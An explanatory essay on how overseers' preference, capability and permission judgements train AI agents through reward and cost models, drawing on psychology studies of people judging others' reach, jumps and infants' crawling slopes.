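# Asking overseers what an agent can safely do rather than what they prefer

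## The questions an overseer can be asked, and how each answer trains an agent

Engineers train many AI agents on human judgement. An agent here is any system that chooses its own actions, such as a household robot or a language model that runs commands on a computer. The overseer is the person (sometimes another model) whose judgements the engineers use to train or check the agent. In the most common arrangement, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the overseer picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. The engineers use many of these choices to fit a function that scores behaviour roughly as the overseer would, and the agent learns to score highly.

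An overseer can also say what the agent can do without harm and what it must not do, which takes different knowledge than stating a preference. Someone may have firm views on how a robot should carry a tray but no idea how steep a ramp it can manage. The agent also learns different things from each kind of answer, even when every answer is honest and correct.

### Can, will, may and better

A dog is standing in front of a garden wall while its owner watches. We could ask the owner whether the dog can jump onto the wall, whether it will try, whether it is allowed to, and whether the owner would rather it jumped up or walked round by the gate.

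The answers can easily differ. A young dog will try to jump walls that are too high for it, and an old dog will refuse some it could clear. The owner may forbid an easy jump because the neighbour's seedlings are on the far side, or may prefer that the dog use the gate but not mind if it jumps the wall.

The four answers also differ in what makes them correct. The answer to "can" is a capability judgement, which is true or false of this dog and this wall and can be tested by letting the dog try several times and counting its successes. The answer to "will" is a forecast of the dog's behaviour, which depends on its mood and its own estimate of the wall. The answer to "may" is a permission judgement, which counting jumps can't settle because it depends on both what the owner believes about the dog and how much risk the owner accepts. The answer to "better" is a preference comparison, and the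 ranking can be the same whether both behaviours are fine or both are dreadful. Psychologists who study infants on slopes have asked parents three of the four as separate questions.

### Affordances

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in a 1966 book. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he defined affordances as what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". For training agents, it is enough to define an affordance more narrowly, as an action that a given body can perform in a given environment.

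In Gibson's example, ground supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure all four properties, but what counts as "enough" depends on the animal's size and weight. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. A seat is a surface at knee height, which is lower for a child than for an adult. Likewise, whether a dog can jump onto a wall depends on both the dog and the wall. An owner who steps over the wall without thinking has to judge it by the length of the dog's legs. Gibson thought people have to learn this. A child first perceives what things afford her, and only later what they afford others.

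An affordance does not depend on what anyone wants. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. They note that a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that should go to sleep soon and would get negative reward from drinking it. They give each action an intent, meaning the outcomes it is supposed to produce. A state affords the action if the actual distribution of outcomes is within a chosen distance of the intended one. This definition does not involve reward. A capability judgement is therefore a claim about how the world responds to the agent's actions, while a preference comparison is a claim about how good the outcomes are, and an overseer can be right about one and wrong about the other.

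Two of Gibson's examples of misperception involve opposite errors about glass. Someone who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it has made a false pass, which means calling an unsafe or impossible action safe. Someone who refuses to step onto a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop because it looks like empty air has made a false block, which means calling a safe action unsafe.

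For walls that differ only in height, the affordance can be described by one number, the action limit, which is the height at which the action stops being possible. This single number is a simplification. Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, point out that the same body facing the same obstacle succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. They describe an affordance by a curve that gives the probability of success at each height, slope or width. Some researchers put the limit where that probability is 50 per cent, others at 67 or 75.

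The curve also helps separate "may" from "can", because whether an agent may attempt a jump depends on the consequences as well as the chance of success. In Franchak and Adolph's example, a 50 per cent chance might be worth taking if failure means getting wedged in a doorway, but not if it means a fall. Suppose the owner gains B from a successful jump and loses L from a failed one. An attempt with probability of success p breaks even when pB = (1 − p)L, or p = L/(B + L). If the loss equals the gain, any wall with better than even odds is acceptable. If the loss is nine times the gain, the owner should want at least a 90 per cent chance of success.

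Suppose the dog clears 50 cm half the time and 45 cm nine times in ten. Two owners who agree completely about the dog, and both put its limit at 50 cm, may still differ in what they permit, one allowing jumps up to 50 cm and the other only up to 45 cm. The more cautious owner keeps a safety margin of 5 cm, which is the gap between the judged action limit and the most that the overseer permits.

### From answers to a training signal

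*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes relative feedback, which compares behaviours, from absolute feedback, which concerns a single behaviour. For example, telling a household robot that it used the duster better than last time is relative feedback, while telling it that it could have broken the glasses is absolute.

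For relative feedback, engineers usually assume that the overseer picks behaviour a over behaviour b with probability

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of a and b, each a single number for how good the behaviour is. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability that the overseer picks a is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if a's reward is higher by 1, and to 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. This is the Bradley–Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1929 and describes its long use in ranking sports players. Nobody observes r directly, so engineers train a network, the reward model, to output numbers that make the overseer's actual picks as probable as possible.

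Absolute feedback about safety takes the form of a violation label, a yes-or-no mark for whether a behaviour broke a rule or limit. The matching assumption is

P(safe) = σ(τ − c(a)),

where c(a) is the cost of a, a number for how far the behaviour goes towards a violation, and τ is the threshold: the cost at which the overseer is as likely to say "safe" as "unsafe". The learned version of c is the cost model. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, read such a label as a comparison in disguise, between the behaviour at hand and an imagined one that sits exactly on the line. Only the gap between τ and c(a) matters, so they set τ to zero, as Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did for the cost models of chatbots.

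With both functions in hand, the agent's task is to

maximise E_π[r(a)] subject to E_π[c(a)] ≤ d.

π is the policy, the agent's rule for choosing what to do. E_π is the average over the behaviour the policy produces, and d is the highest average cost the engineers accept. The second half is a constraint, a limit the agent's behaviour must respect however much reward the agent would gain by crossing it. A common way to enforce it is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and keep raising λ while the average cost exceeds d, because with a fixed λ a large enough reward could always outweigh the penalty for a violation.

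The constraint limits only the average cost, though, so an agent can sometimes exceed the limit. If cost is height, a robot that attempts 30 cm half the time and 70 cm the other half meets a limit of 50 cm. One remedy is to score each step as 0 if it is safe and 1 if it is unsafe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) does this on the grounds that people find safe-or-unsafe labels simpler to give. The expected cost is then the average number of violations (ignoring any discount for later steps), and setting the limit d to 0 rules out all violations.

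### What each kind of answer leaves open

Take any reward function r and add a constant k to it everywhere, so that r′(a) = r(a) + k. Then

r′(a) − r′(b) = (r(a) + k) − (r(b) + k) = r(a) − r(b).

Two reward functions that differ only by a constant predict exactly the same picks, because the constant drops out of every comparison. Suppose the engineers want the robot to refuse anything with negative reward. One reward model gives two climbs rewards of −3 and −1, and another gives them 7 and 9. The robot would refuse both climbs under the first model and neither under the second, but the engineers can't learn which model is right from any number of comparisons between climbs.

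An overseer's hesitation helps up to a point, since people waver more over close calls. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if overseers err in the way the formula assumes, the frequency of their errors reveals how large the differences in reward are, whereas an overseer who never errs reveals essentially only an order. Even the sizes of the differences don't determine the constant. In the paper's analysis, the overseer can determine it by comparing a stretch of behaviour with an empty one, whose total reward is zero by definition.

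*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) does something similar for chatbots by adding an outside option, which lets the person reject every response on offer. The reward of a response becomes the logarithm of the odds that people choose it over rejection, so a positive reward means the response is "good enough". Without this option, a system that generates many responses and keeps the top-scoring one may keep a bad response because the others were worse.

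Yes-or-no labels can also fix the zero point. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) model each response as having an average reward and a spread of opinion around it. Comparisons then leave the scale undetermined as well as the zero point, because doubling every average and every spread doesn't change any prediction. They prove that two labels per response, one for each of two fixed thresholds, determine both. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84 per cent of judgements put a response above 0 while 50 per cent put it above 1. Under their bell-curve assumption, the average and standard deviation must both be 1.

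Labels don't distinguish between safe options. If the overseer's line is at 55 cm, ledges of 30 and 40 cm both get the answer "safe", which gives the robot no reason to choose one over the other. The formula gives a slightly higher chance of "safe" at 30 cm, but with cost in centimetres both chances are within one in a million of certainty, so the difference would be too small to notice. Even a perfectly measured cost would rank behaviours by safety, not usefulness, so lying still on the floor would rank near the top.

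*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) describes an extreme case in which labels add nothing. The task is to estimate the centre of a bell curve from samples, and every possible sample has a positive quality score, so every label is "yes". Using a hundred times as many samples reduces the error about tenfold with labels and about a hundredfold with comparisons.

All this is a reason to collect both kinds of answer. Skalse and colleagues prove that when each of two sources settles something the other leaves open, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. But even both kinds of answer together can mislead about an average. Suppose four runs of a robot have true costs of 2, 4, 6 and 48, and the limit is 10 both for a single run and for the average. The true average is 15, which breaks the constraint. A cost model that outputs 2, 4, 6 and 12 ranks the runs correctly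 and puts each on the correct side of the limit, but its average is 6, so the policy as a whole wrongly passes.

Li and colleagues argue that real costs are often lopsided in this way, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to stay in trouble for some time. They also argue that Bradley–Terry cost models tend to miss the long tail. To correct this, they train the model to place unsafe runs an extra distance δ beyond the line, which stretches the upper end of the costs. This shifts the costs in the right direction, but somebody still has to choose δ.

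### A robot that earns reward for height

Suppose the robot can climb any ledge up to 50 cm and falls at anything higher. The overseer believes the limit is 55 cm and labels ledges accordingly. Reward and cost both equal the ledge's height, and the engineers set both τ and d to 55. The robot attempts the same ledge each time, so the average is that ledge's height. Maximising height subject to height ≤ 55 gives 55 cm, and the robot falls on every attempt.

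The overseer's labels are 95 per cent accurate over ledges from 0 to 100 cm, with errors only between 50 and 55 cm. A robot that picked at random among the approved ledges would fall about one time in eleven. The trained robot always falls because optimisation takes it to the top of the approved range, where the labels are wrong. A mistake lower in the range, such as wrongly blocking a 20 cm ledge, would not have affected its choice. If the overseer had instead set the limit 5 cm too low, the robot would climb 45 cm safely and lose 5 cm of height.

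More labels would not have helped, because they would have converged on 55 cm, where the overseer thinks the limit is, and the robot's legs give out at 50 cm. The overseer labels 30 and 40 cm "safe" and 60 cm "unsafe", which puts the overseer's limit between 40 and 60 cm. Five more labels, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow that 20 cm range to less than 1 cm around 55 cm.

Suppose the overseer instead compares the same three ledges after watching the climbs, including the fall at 60 cm, and ranks 40 first, then 30, then 60. The reward model learns that 40 is better than 30, which the labels could not show, and that 60 is the worst of the three. The ranking doesn't show where between 40 and 60 cm ledges become unsafe. A limit of 41 cm and a limit of 59 cm both fit it, and the score at 55 depends on how the network happens to fill the gap. The ranking also doesn't show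 that 60 is unsafe rather than just less good. If the robot faces ledges of 60 and 70 cm, it will attempt whichever scores higher, unless staying on the ground was among the options that the overseer compared.

The overseer's false belief can also affect the agent's training through comparisons. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback on observed behaviour from feedback on hypothetical behaviour. If this overseer is asked to imagine the robot climbing 50 cm and 55 cm, they think both are possible and pick the higher. Watching the robot try would correct the belief, but the robot would fall.

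A safety margin can protect the robot without it having to fall first. If the overseer overestimates the robot's 50 cm limit by e cm and subtracts a margin of m cm, the robot climbs to 50 + e − m cm. It stays on its feet as long as m is at least e. If the overestimate is 5 cm, a 3 cm margin still lets the robot climb to 52 cm and fall. A 10 cm margin keeps it safe at 45 cm, 5 cm below its limit.

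## Judging what another person can reach, sit on or catch

How wide a safety margin has to be depends on how wrong the overseer's estimate of the action limit is likely to be. Psychologists have measured such errors in people judging other people. This ought to be the easy case, because both people have the same kind of body and everyone has watched thousands of people sit down and reach for things. In these experiments, an observer, who does the overseer's job, judges what an actor can do.

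### The highest step and the easiest step

The work on other people grew out of earlier work on people's own bodies, particularly on stairs. In *Perceiving affordances* (1984), Warren varied the height of steps relative to the climber's legs. He used a mechanical model of the body to predict the highest step people could climb, and measurements of the energy they spent climbing to predict the least tiring step, which they should like best. According to a summary in Ji and Pan's *Can I Choose a Throwable Object for You?* (2019), the highest climbable step was about 88 per cent of leg length and the best step about a quarter. Both fractions held for long and short legs, and people could pick out both heights by eye.

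Someone with 80 cm legs can therefore climb a step of about 70 cm but prefers one of 20 cm. As with the robot's ledges, ranking steps by comfort would not show the highest one a person can climb. We can calculate the limit from the preferred height only if we know what fraction of leg length each one is. In this example the fractions are 88 per cent and a quarter, so the limit is about three and a half times the preferred height. Older people can climb a smaller fraction of their leg length and people with very flexible joints a larger one, and nobody starts out knowing the fraction for a robot.

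### Seats for tall and short actors

In *Perceiving affordances for another person's actions*, Stoffregen and colleagues (1999) asked observers to judge the highest seat that a tall actor and a short actor could each sit on, and the seat height that each would prefer. The second judgment is about the actor's preference, so the actor can show whether it is right by choosing a seat. By contrast, observers could hardly be mistaken about which seat they would like the actor to use.

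Observers adjusted the height of a seat to show the maximum height an actor could sit on and the height the actor would prefer. According to Ji and Pan, they could do this whether they met the actor in person or saw only a point-light display, a film in which a few moving dots mark the actor's body. They set the seat higher for the maximum than for the preferred height, and higher for the tall actor than for the short one. This pattern shows that they could distinguish the two heights and the two actors, but not that either judgement was accurate, because an observer who set every seat 10 cm too low would have produced it too.

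The psychologists expressed each judgement in centimetres, as a fraction of the observer's leg length and as a fraction of the actor's. Observers chose different seat heights for the two actors, so they were not thinking only of their own legs. The heights were also different fractions of the two actors' leg lengths, whereas Warren's results suggest that observers would use a fixed fraction. Ji and Pan count this difference against the idea that a simple body measurement sets the scale.

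An earlier conference paper on the same task, *Perception of affordances from dynamic displays*, makes the difference look less like a mistake. The researchers found that the judgements reflected the true order of the actors' capabilities only after they divided each judgement by the actor's leg length. This makes sense if the two actors could sit on seats at different fractions of their leg length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tall actor has 100 cm legs and can sit on an 85 cm seat, while the short actor has 75 cm legs and can sit on a 68 cm seat. The tall actor can use the higher seat, as anyone could guess from their height, but the short actor can sit higher relative to leg length, at 91 per cent against 85. An observer who gets that second order right must have noticed more than height.

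In the conference paper, observers told the tall and short actors apart only when the display contained direct information about relations. *Joint Action*, a review of how people coordinate, identifies the useful relation for sitting as that between the chair's height and the actor's leg length. A figure made of dots has no obvious size, but a chair beside it presumably indicates one.

### Jumping, and what observers learn from other movements

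Observers judge most accurately the actions that depend mostly on size. Creem-Regehr, Gagnon and colleagues (2013), in *Relating spatial perspective taking to the perception of other's affordances*, describe an experiment on standing reach by the psychologist Veronica Ramenzoni and colleagues. Observers stood on the floor or on one of two steps and judged how high they themselves could reach, or how high an actor of a different size could reach from the floor. The average estimate was close to the true height for both themselves and the actor. Standing on a step raises the observer's eyes but not the actor's arm, so observers who measured upwards from their own eye level would have misjudged the actor's reach.

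How high someone can reach by jumping is harder to see, because it depends on how hard their legs can push. Other movements can help, since the way a person walks also depends on the forces their legs produce. Ji and Pan summarise another of Ramenzoni's experiments, in which the researchers attached weights to the actor. Observers picked up the change from the actor's movements and adjusted their estimates of the jump accordingly. Weast-Knapp, Shockley and colleagues likewise report in *Perception of another person's maximum reach-with-jump height from walking kinematics* that estimates improve after observers see the person walk.

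Practice at judging doesn't have the same effect. Ramenzoni, Davis and colleagues (2010), in *Perceiving action boundaries*, had people repeatedly estimate, without feedback, how high they and an actor could reach by jumping. At first the estimates were too low for both. Over time people got better at judging themselves but no better at judging the actor. In a second experiment, people who watched the actor lift a weight by squatting improved their estimates for the actor, while people who watched the actor rotate from the waist did not. An overseer who repeatedly labels the same agent may therefore keep making the same error unless something shows them what the agent's body can do.

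Seeing the action itself helps even more. In an experiment that Creem-Regehr and colleagues review, adults judged how far a five-year-old boy could step and how high he could reach, both standing and jumping. After watching him try, they judged his step and jumping reach more accurately, but their estimates of his standing reach hardly changed.

The evidence on movement is mixed, however. Creem-Regehr and colleagues also describe a study in which basketball players became better at judging an actor's jump after seeing the actor move, while novices did not. The players were no better than novices at judging sitting height. In a master's thesis at the University of Utah, *Perceiving action-Scaled affordances for others*, Pointon (2019) found no sign that the actor's movements influenced estimates. Half the participants watched squats and half watched calf raises. Both involve pushing upwards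 with the legs, so the comparison was less likely to show a difference than one between squatting and twisting.

### Calling a ball out of reach

In all these tasks, the limit stays fixed while the observer judges it. With a ball in flight, an actor who could have reached it half a second ago may no longer be able to. *Perceiving the affordance of interceptability for another* tested whether observers can tell when it has become too late for someone else to reach the ball. In the experiment, published in 2025, observers watched replays of a woman's attempts to hit balls with a paddle, which she had moved along the bottom of a large screen using a slider. The paddle always started on the right, and the balls came down the screen along 25 basic paths in either 1.2 or 0.8 seconds. She called "no" as soon as a ball looked out of reach.

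Thirty-six students watched 150 of these attempts. They saw only the ball and the paddle, and they too called "no" as soon as they thought she couldn't intercept the ball. They did so on 1,488 of 5,397 trials (27.6 per cent), while the actor herself had called "no" on 39 of 150 (26 per cent). These similar rates don't show that they called "no" on the same balls, because two people calling at random about this often would agree on only 61 per cent of balls. But the observers, like the actor, called "no" more often when the ball was fast and when it was heading for a point far from the paddle's start. On average, they called 0.82 seconds after the ball began to move, and she called after 0.77 seconds.

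For a third of the students, the picture disappeared once the ball was three-quarters of the way down. They called "no" later than the others, at 0.92 seconds on average, but about as often, so they could evidently tell that a miss was coming without seeing it.

The researchers compared patterns of calls without scoring them as right or wrong. They explain that a ball's path and speed don't settle whether it is catchable, since the same person may reach it after an early start and miss it after a late one. That leaves the actor's own opinion as the standard. If she gave up on some balls she could have reached, an observer who agreed with her made the same false block.

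The recordings may also have given observers a hint, because the actor was free to stop trying after she called "no", and observers could have seen the paddle slow down or stop before they made their own call. This can't be the whole explanation, because one group of observers called earlier on average than she did, at 0.74 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that observers could also have got to know her over 150 attempts, since she was the only actor.

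### Right order, wrong limit

Estimates of how far another person can long jump can be far off. In *So You Think You Can Jump?*, Ramenzoni (2020) asked 38 students how far they, a male model and a female model could jump. An experimenter cranked a ball along a 3-metre frame, and the student said when it reached the farthest point where the jumper could land. The models stood still at the far end of the frame, and the students had never seen them before.

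| Jumper | Height (cm) | Actual jump (cm) | Estimated jump (cm) | Actual jump ÷ height | Estimated jump ÷ height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (average) | 173.7 | 150.6 | 136.5 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Female model | 160.5 | 160.0 | 125.9 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Male model | 185.5 | 215.7 | 148.1 | 1.16 | 0.80 |

The students correctly judged that the male model could jump farther than the female model, but they estimated the gap at 22 cm when it was 56 cm. They also ranked themselves and the female model in the wrong order. On average, they expected to jump 11 cm farther than she would, but she jumped 9 cm farther than they did.

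The last two columns suggest why. The average estimate was close to 80 per cent of the jumper's height in every row, as if the students had judged by height alone. The models jumped much farther for their height than the students did, and a person standing still gives little sign of that. Ramenzoni adds that the frame may have been too short for people to judge the male model properly.

These estimates would be safe but too strict as limits for an agent. They would block the male model's jumps between 148 and 216 cm, all of which he can make. An engineer might try to correct for this by dividing the estimates by 0.69, since the average estimate for the male model was 69 per cent of his real jump. That gives roughly the right limit for him. For the female model it gives 182 cm, which is 22 cm farther than she can jump, so the corrected limit would allow jumps she cannot make.

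The direction of the error also varies by task. *Older adults do not consistently overestimate their action opportunities across different settings* cites a review which found that people judging their own bodies tend to underestimate their ability to fit through openings and overestimate their ability to reach objects or cross obstacles. Ramenzoni's participants underestimated jumping ability, although jumping looks more like reaching than like fitting through a gap. The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict for a new action.

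Estimates can also be accurate on average when individual errors are large. Jones, Widlus and Garcia (2020), in *Does lacking information about your affordances impact your perception of others' affordances?*, had 34 students direct a woman towards or away from a hanging object until she seemed just able to reach it. Her actual reach was 96 cm, and the students' estimates missed it by 17 per cent on average, or about 17 cm. This is compatible with the ratios close to 1 that Ramenzoni and colleagues found for standing reach, since one guess 20 per cent too high and another 20 per cent too low give an average ratio of 1. Jones and colleagues ignored the direction of each error so that high and low guesses would not cancel out. An agent that learns its limits from a single overseer has no other overseers' estimates to offset that person's error.

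Observers who only have to rank options can do well without knowing any limit. In Ji and Pan's experiment, 20 experienced throwers hefted 16 balls, with four weights in each of four sizes. For each of four other people, they ranked the balls of each size by how far that person could throw them. The rankings agreed fairly well with the actual throws. In a second experiment, observers did as well with a photograph of the thrower as with a video of a throw.

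None of these observers had to estimate how far a ball would go, although the two men's best throws averaged 37 metres and the two women's averaged 25. If about the same weights suit everyone, an observer could have ranked the balls by imagining their own throw.

### The actor's body or the observer's own

Psychologists disagree about how observers make these judgements. In one account, observers pick up information about the actor from their size and movements and relate it directly to the chair or the ball. In the other, which its supporters call embodied simulation, observers first work out what they could do themselves and then adjust for the differences between the two bodies. If the second account is right, overseers should judge less accurately the less the agent's body resembles a human one, because they have more to adjust for.

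The long-jump averages fit both accounts. Students would arrive at 126 cm for the female model and 146 cm for the male one whether they scaled their own estimated jump by height or assumed that anybody can jump 79 per cent of their height. Ramenzoni also found that students who gave higher estimates of their own jump, relative to what they could really do, tended to give higher estimates for the models (the correlations were 0.58 and 0.54). They may have projected from their own bodies, but misreading distances along the frame would produce the same correlations. An experiment that separates the accounts has to change the observer while keeping the actor the same.

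*Judging others by our own capabilities* (Jarrett, 2008) describes a 2008 experiment by Ramenzoni and colleagues. Participants raised or lowered a plastic cylinder on a pulley to show how high they and a woman could jump. Half wore ankle weights and gave their estimates twice, once standing still and once after walking for five minutes with the weights on. Their second estimates were lower for both themselves and the woman, who wore no weights. The other half walked without weights, and their estimates didn't change.

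This is the best evidence for projection, because the researchers changed nothing about the woman. But tiring legs might instead make the cylinder look higher, in which case people would lower it for any jumper without using their own bodies as a model of the jumper's. Either way, the result is a problem for anyone who collects capability judgements, since people's estimates of the woman's limit fell because their own legs were heavy.

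Pointon found a more specific link. Participants' estimates of the actor's jumping reach varied with their own jumping reach but not with their own long jump, while their estimates of the actor's long jump varied only with their own long jump. A general tendency of athletic people to guess high would not produce this pattern. Familiarity with each kind of jump might, however, because the study compared people who already differed in ability rather than assigning abilities to them.

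Several results are evidence against projection. Jones and colleagues tested it directly. In half the trials, the students held their arms behind their backs, which in earlier work had made people worse at judging their own reach. If they were using their own reach as a model, they should also have become worse at judging the woman's. Instead, their average error was slightly smaller, at 16.3 per cent compared with 18.3 per cent when their arms were free.

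The students' estimates were also closer to the woman's reach than to their own, differing from hers by 17 per cent and from their own by 21 per cent. Students whose reach differed most from hers made smaller errors. All three predictions failed, and none of the differences was in the expected direction. This doesn't show that projection never happens, since people surely remember roughly how long their arms are.

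Memory experiments are consistent with this. In *Perceiving and Remembering Affordances for Others Are Continuous Processes*, people reported from memory how high another person could reach, and their answers followed that person's ability rather than their own. In the 2010 jumping study, people's estimates for themselves improved but their estimates for the actor did not, which would be unlikely if they based one estimate on the other.

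In the ball experiment, 24 of the 36 observers first practised with the paddle, and this made no significant difference to their calls. This result adds little to the case, because the practice balls were all slow enough to reach, so observers could practise the movement without finding out where their own limit was.

An observer who attends only to the actor may still misjudge the actor's height. In *Judgments of others' heights are biased toward the height of the perceiver*, people's estimates of others' heights were biased towards their own height and towards the average height of the people they were judging. A tall observer who applies the correct fraction to their estimate of a short actor's height will therefore set the limit too high, so the observer's body can affect the answer even if the observer doesn't simulate the action. The bias towards the average also makes observers underestimate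 the differences between actors, much as the students underestimated the difference between the two long jumpers.

Creem-Regehr and colleagues propose a compromise in which observers rely on the actor's body when they have enough information about it and on their own when they don't. This fits the good results for standing reach, where observers can see the relevant lengths. It also fits the effect of the ankle weights, if the participants knew too little about how the woman jumped. It fits Pointon's result less well, because those observers saw the actor squat or do calf raises and their own abilities still predicted their estimates. The compromise can explain that result only if the movements were uninformative. Without an independent measure of how much information is enough, it can accommodate almost any result.

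Jones and colleagues suggest an experiment that could disprove this compromise. Observers, with their arms either free or held back, would judge their own abilities and an actor's, with or without information about the actor. If the compromise is right, holding back the observers' arms should make them worse at judging the actor only when they know little about the actor.

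## Parents judging the slopes their infants can crawl down

Unlike these observers, parents decide many times a day whether the actor is allowed to try, whenever they let a child onto the stairs or close the gate. They have watched the child for months, which gives them an advantage over students judging a stranger's jump. But they are judging crawling, which they haven't done themselves for decades.

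In *Ensuring Safety and Providing Challenge*, Ishak, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2007) asked the mothers and fathers of 34 infants what their baby could do and what they would let the baby do. The infants were 11 months old and could all crawl at least 3 metres on hands and knees, but none could walk yet.

### Three settings of one ramp

Each parent had a remote control that tilted a carpeted ramp to any angle between flat and vertical. Parents could look at the ramp from the top, the bottom or the side, but they couldn't see the experimenter's protractor. Each parent adjusted the ramp while the other waited in a different room. The experimenter told them to imagine their baby at the top, about to crawl down, and asked for three settings.

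Parents judged the steepest slope their baby "can successfully crawl down" in its normal crawling position. They also judged the steepest slope the baby "would try to crawl down", "even if he or she fell", and the steepest they "would permit" the baby to crawl down alone while they were all the way across the room.

The extra conditions help keep the questions separate. An attempt counts even if the baby falls, so a parent who thinks the baby is reckless can name a slope far beyond its ability. A parent across the room can't catch the baby, and so must decide what to allow based on what the baby can manage alone.

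| Steepest slope | Question word | Average setting | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baby could crawl down | can | 23.87° | 7.14° |
| The baby would try | will | 37.18° | 15.75° |
| The parent would permit | may | 21.90° | 6.85° |

Parents expected their babies to try slopes about 13° steeper than the babies could manage. Nine in ten expected their baby to try slopes at least 2° too steep, and one mother and three fathers thought their baby would try to crawl down a vertical drop.

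Experienced crawlers are more careful than that. Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues (2008), in *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific*, tested 26 crawlers aged 12 months on a similar ramp. The infants set off on 15 per cent of trials when the slope was 10° beyond their limit, and on 2 per cent when it was 50° beyond. Parents who said their baby would try a slope somewhat beyond the limit may therefore have been right, in the loose sense that the baby would sometimes try it, but the four who expected an attempt at a vertical drop were very probably wrong.

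### Permission follows believed ability

Ishak and colleagues then looked for what predicted how steep a slope parents would permit. The parent's sex, the baby's sex and its birth order together explained 15 per cent of the variation. Adding the parent's beliefs about the baby's ability and risk-taking raised the figure to about three quarters. With all these factors included, only the parent's belief about the baby's ability was associated with the slope permitted. Parents permitted about 0.8° more for each extra degree they thought the baby could manage (coefficient .79).

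Expected risk-taking made no detectable difference, which is reasonable because the question was about one ramp at one angle. If the baby can crawl down that slope, its willingness to try steeper ones does no harm. A sensible parent would have to take boldness into account in a playground with several slides, where the baby could pick the steepest.

On average, parents permitted slopes only slightly shallower than those they thought their baby could manage. This safety margin averaged 2.96° for mothers and 0.98° for fathers. Parents of boys kept a margin of 3.43°, while parents of girls kept almost none (0.11°). Five mothers and 14 fathers had negative margins, meaning that on average they permitted slopes steeper than they thought the baby could manage. One of these fathers exceeded his estimate by 24°, and the other 18 parents exceeded theirs by an average of 4.8°.

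Ishak and colleagues point out that parents often coax children beyond their current abilities when teaching them to talk or play. On the ramp, most parents instead chose slopes shallower than the steepest their infant could crawl down, perhaps because a fall can do far more harm than a mispronounced word.

However, a margin of 2° is not necessarily rash. The experimenter never told parents how often the baby had to succeed for a slope to count as one it could crawl down "successfully". Parents needed little extra margin if they named a slope the baby would manage every time, but much more if they named one it would manage half the time, and their answers don't show which they meant.

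Anyone who collects only permissions faces the same ambiguity. A mother who forbids a 25° slope may think her baby can't manage it, or she may think the baby can manage 28° but want a 3° safety margin. Adding the average margin to the steepest slope she allows would give only a rough estimate of her belief, because margins varied a lot between parents. If mothers' margins follow a bell curve, about a third fall outside the range from −2.5° to 8.4°.

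### Changing answers and disagreeing couples

Each parent answered every question four times. Their settings for one question typically varied by 11 or 12 per cent of the average, which for ability and permission is between 2° and 3°, about as large as the margin. As a result, 40 of the 68 parents permitted a slope above their own ability estimate in at least one round. Only 19 of them did so when their four rounds were averaged. Judging by their averages, the other 21 intended to be at least as strict as their estimate but didn't manage it every time.

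The ramp started flat on two of the four rounds and vertical on the other two. For all three questions, parents chose steeper slopes when they lowered the ramp from vertical than when they raised it from flat. Ishak and colleagues could average over the two starting positions, but an engineer who asked overseers to set a limit with a slider that always started at the dangerous end would probably get looser limits than if it started at the safe end.

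Mothers and fathers of the same baby hardly agreed on how much margin to keep. The correlation between their margins was .04. With 34 couples, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −.3 and .4, but a strong one is unlikely. For 17 babies both parents kept a margin, and for two babies neither did. If we paired these mothers and fathers at random, we would expect 17.1 and 2.1.

Careless ramp-setting can't explain much of the variation in parents' margins. Each margin is the difference between two averages of four settings, and the variation between settings alone would give that difference a standard deviation of about 2°. The actual standard deviations were 5.4° for mothers and 7.0° for fathers, so parents did differ in how much margin they wanted. Knowing one parent's margin barely helped predict the other's.

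A father may therefore let a baby crawl down a slope that its mother forbids, even though the baby's ability is the same with both. Like the two dog owners with different margins, both parents may judge that ability correctly and differ only in the risk they accept.

### What the ramp study leaves open

The order of the questions makes the link between permission and believed ability less certain. Ishak and colleagues varied whether parents answered the ability question or the attempt question first, but always asked the permission question last. By then, every parent had set the ramp eight times, including four times to show what they believed the baby could do. Some may have remembered that setting and made the ramp slightly shallower. This would produce a strong link between permission and believed ability even if parents normally decide what to allow in another way, such as by how a slope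 makes them feel. A group of parents asked only the permission question would have shown whether the small margin between the two depends on the order.

The sample was also narrow. All the families lived in New York City, 85 per cent described themselves as European American, and all but two mothers and two fathers had a college degree. Parents with less money or more children may keep different margins, and the same parents may keep different margins if the ramp is concrete instead of carpeted.

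The most serious gap is that nobody tested the infants, so we can't tell whether any parent's estimate was right. As a rough comparison, the crawlers whom Adolph and colleagues tested could crawl down slopes of 20.3° on average, with individual limits from 10° to 34°. The parents in the earlier study permitted 21.9°, which would be 1.6° too steep for the average crawler in this group.

That comparison doesn't show that the parents were wrong, because the babies tested were different and a month older, and the test probably underestimated what they could do. Adolph and colleagues set each infant's limit at the steepest slope it crawled down on at least two thirds of trials. They counted a refusal as a failure, so a baby who could crawl down a slope but refused to do so got the same score as one who fell. Sixty-five per cent of the crawlers occasionally succeeded on slopes 2° to 6° steeper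 than their limit.

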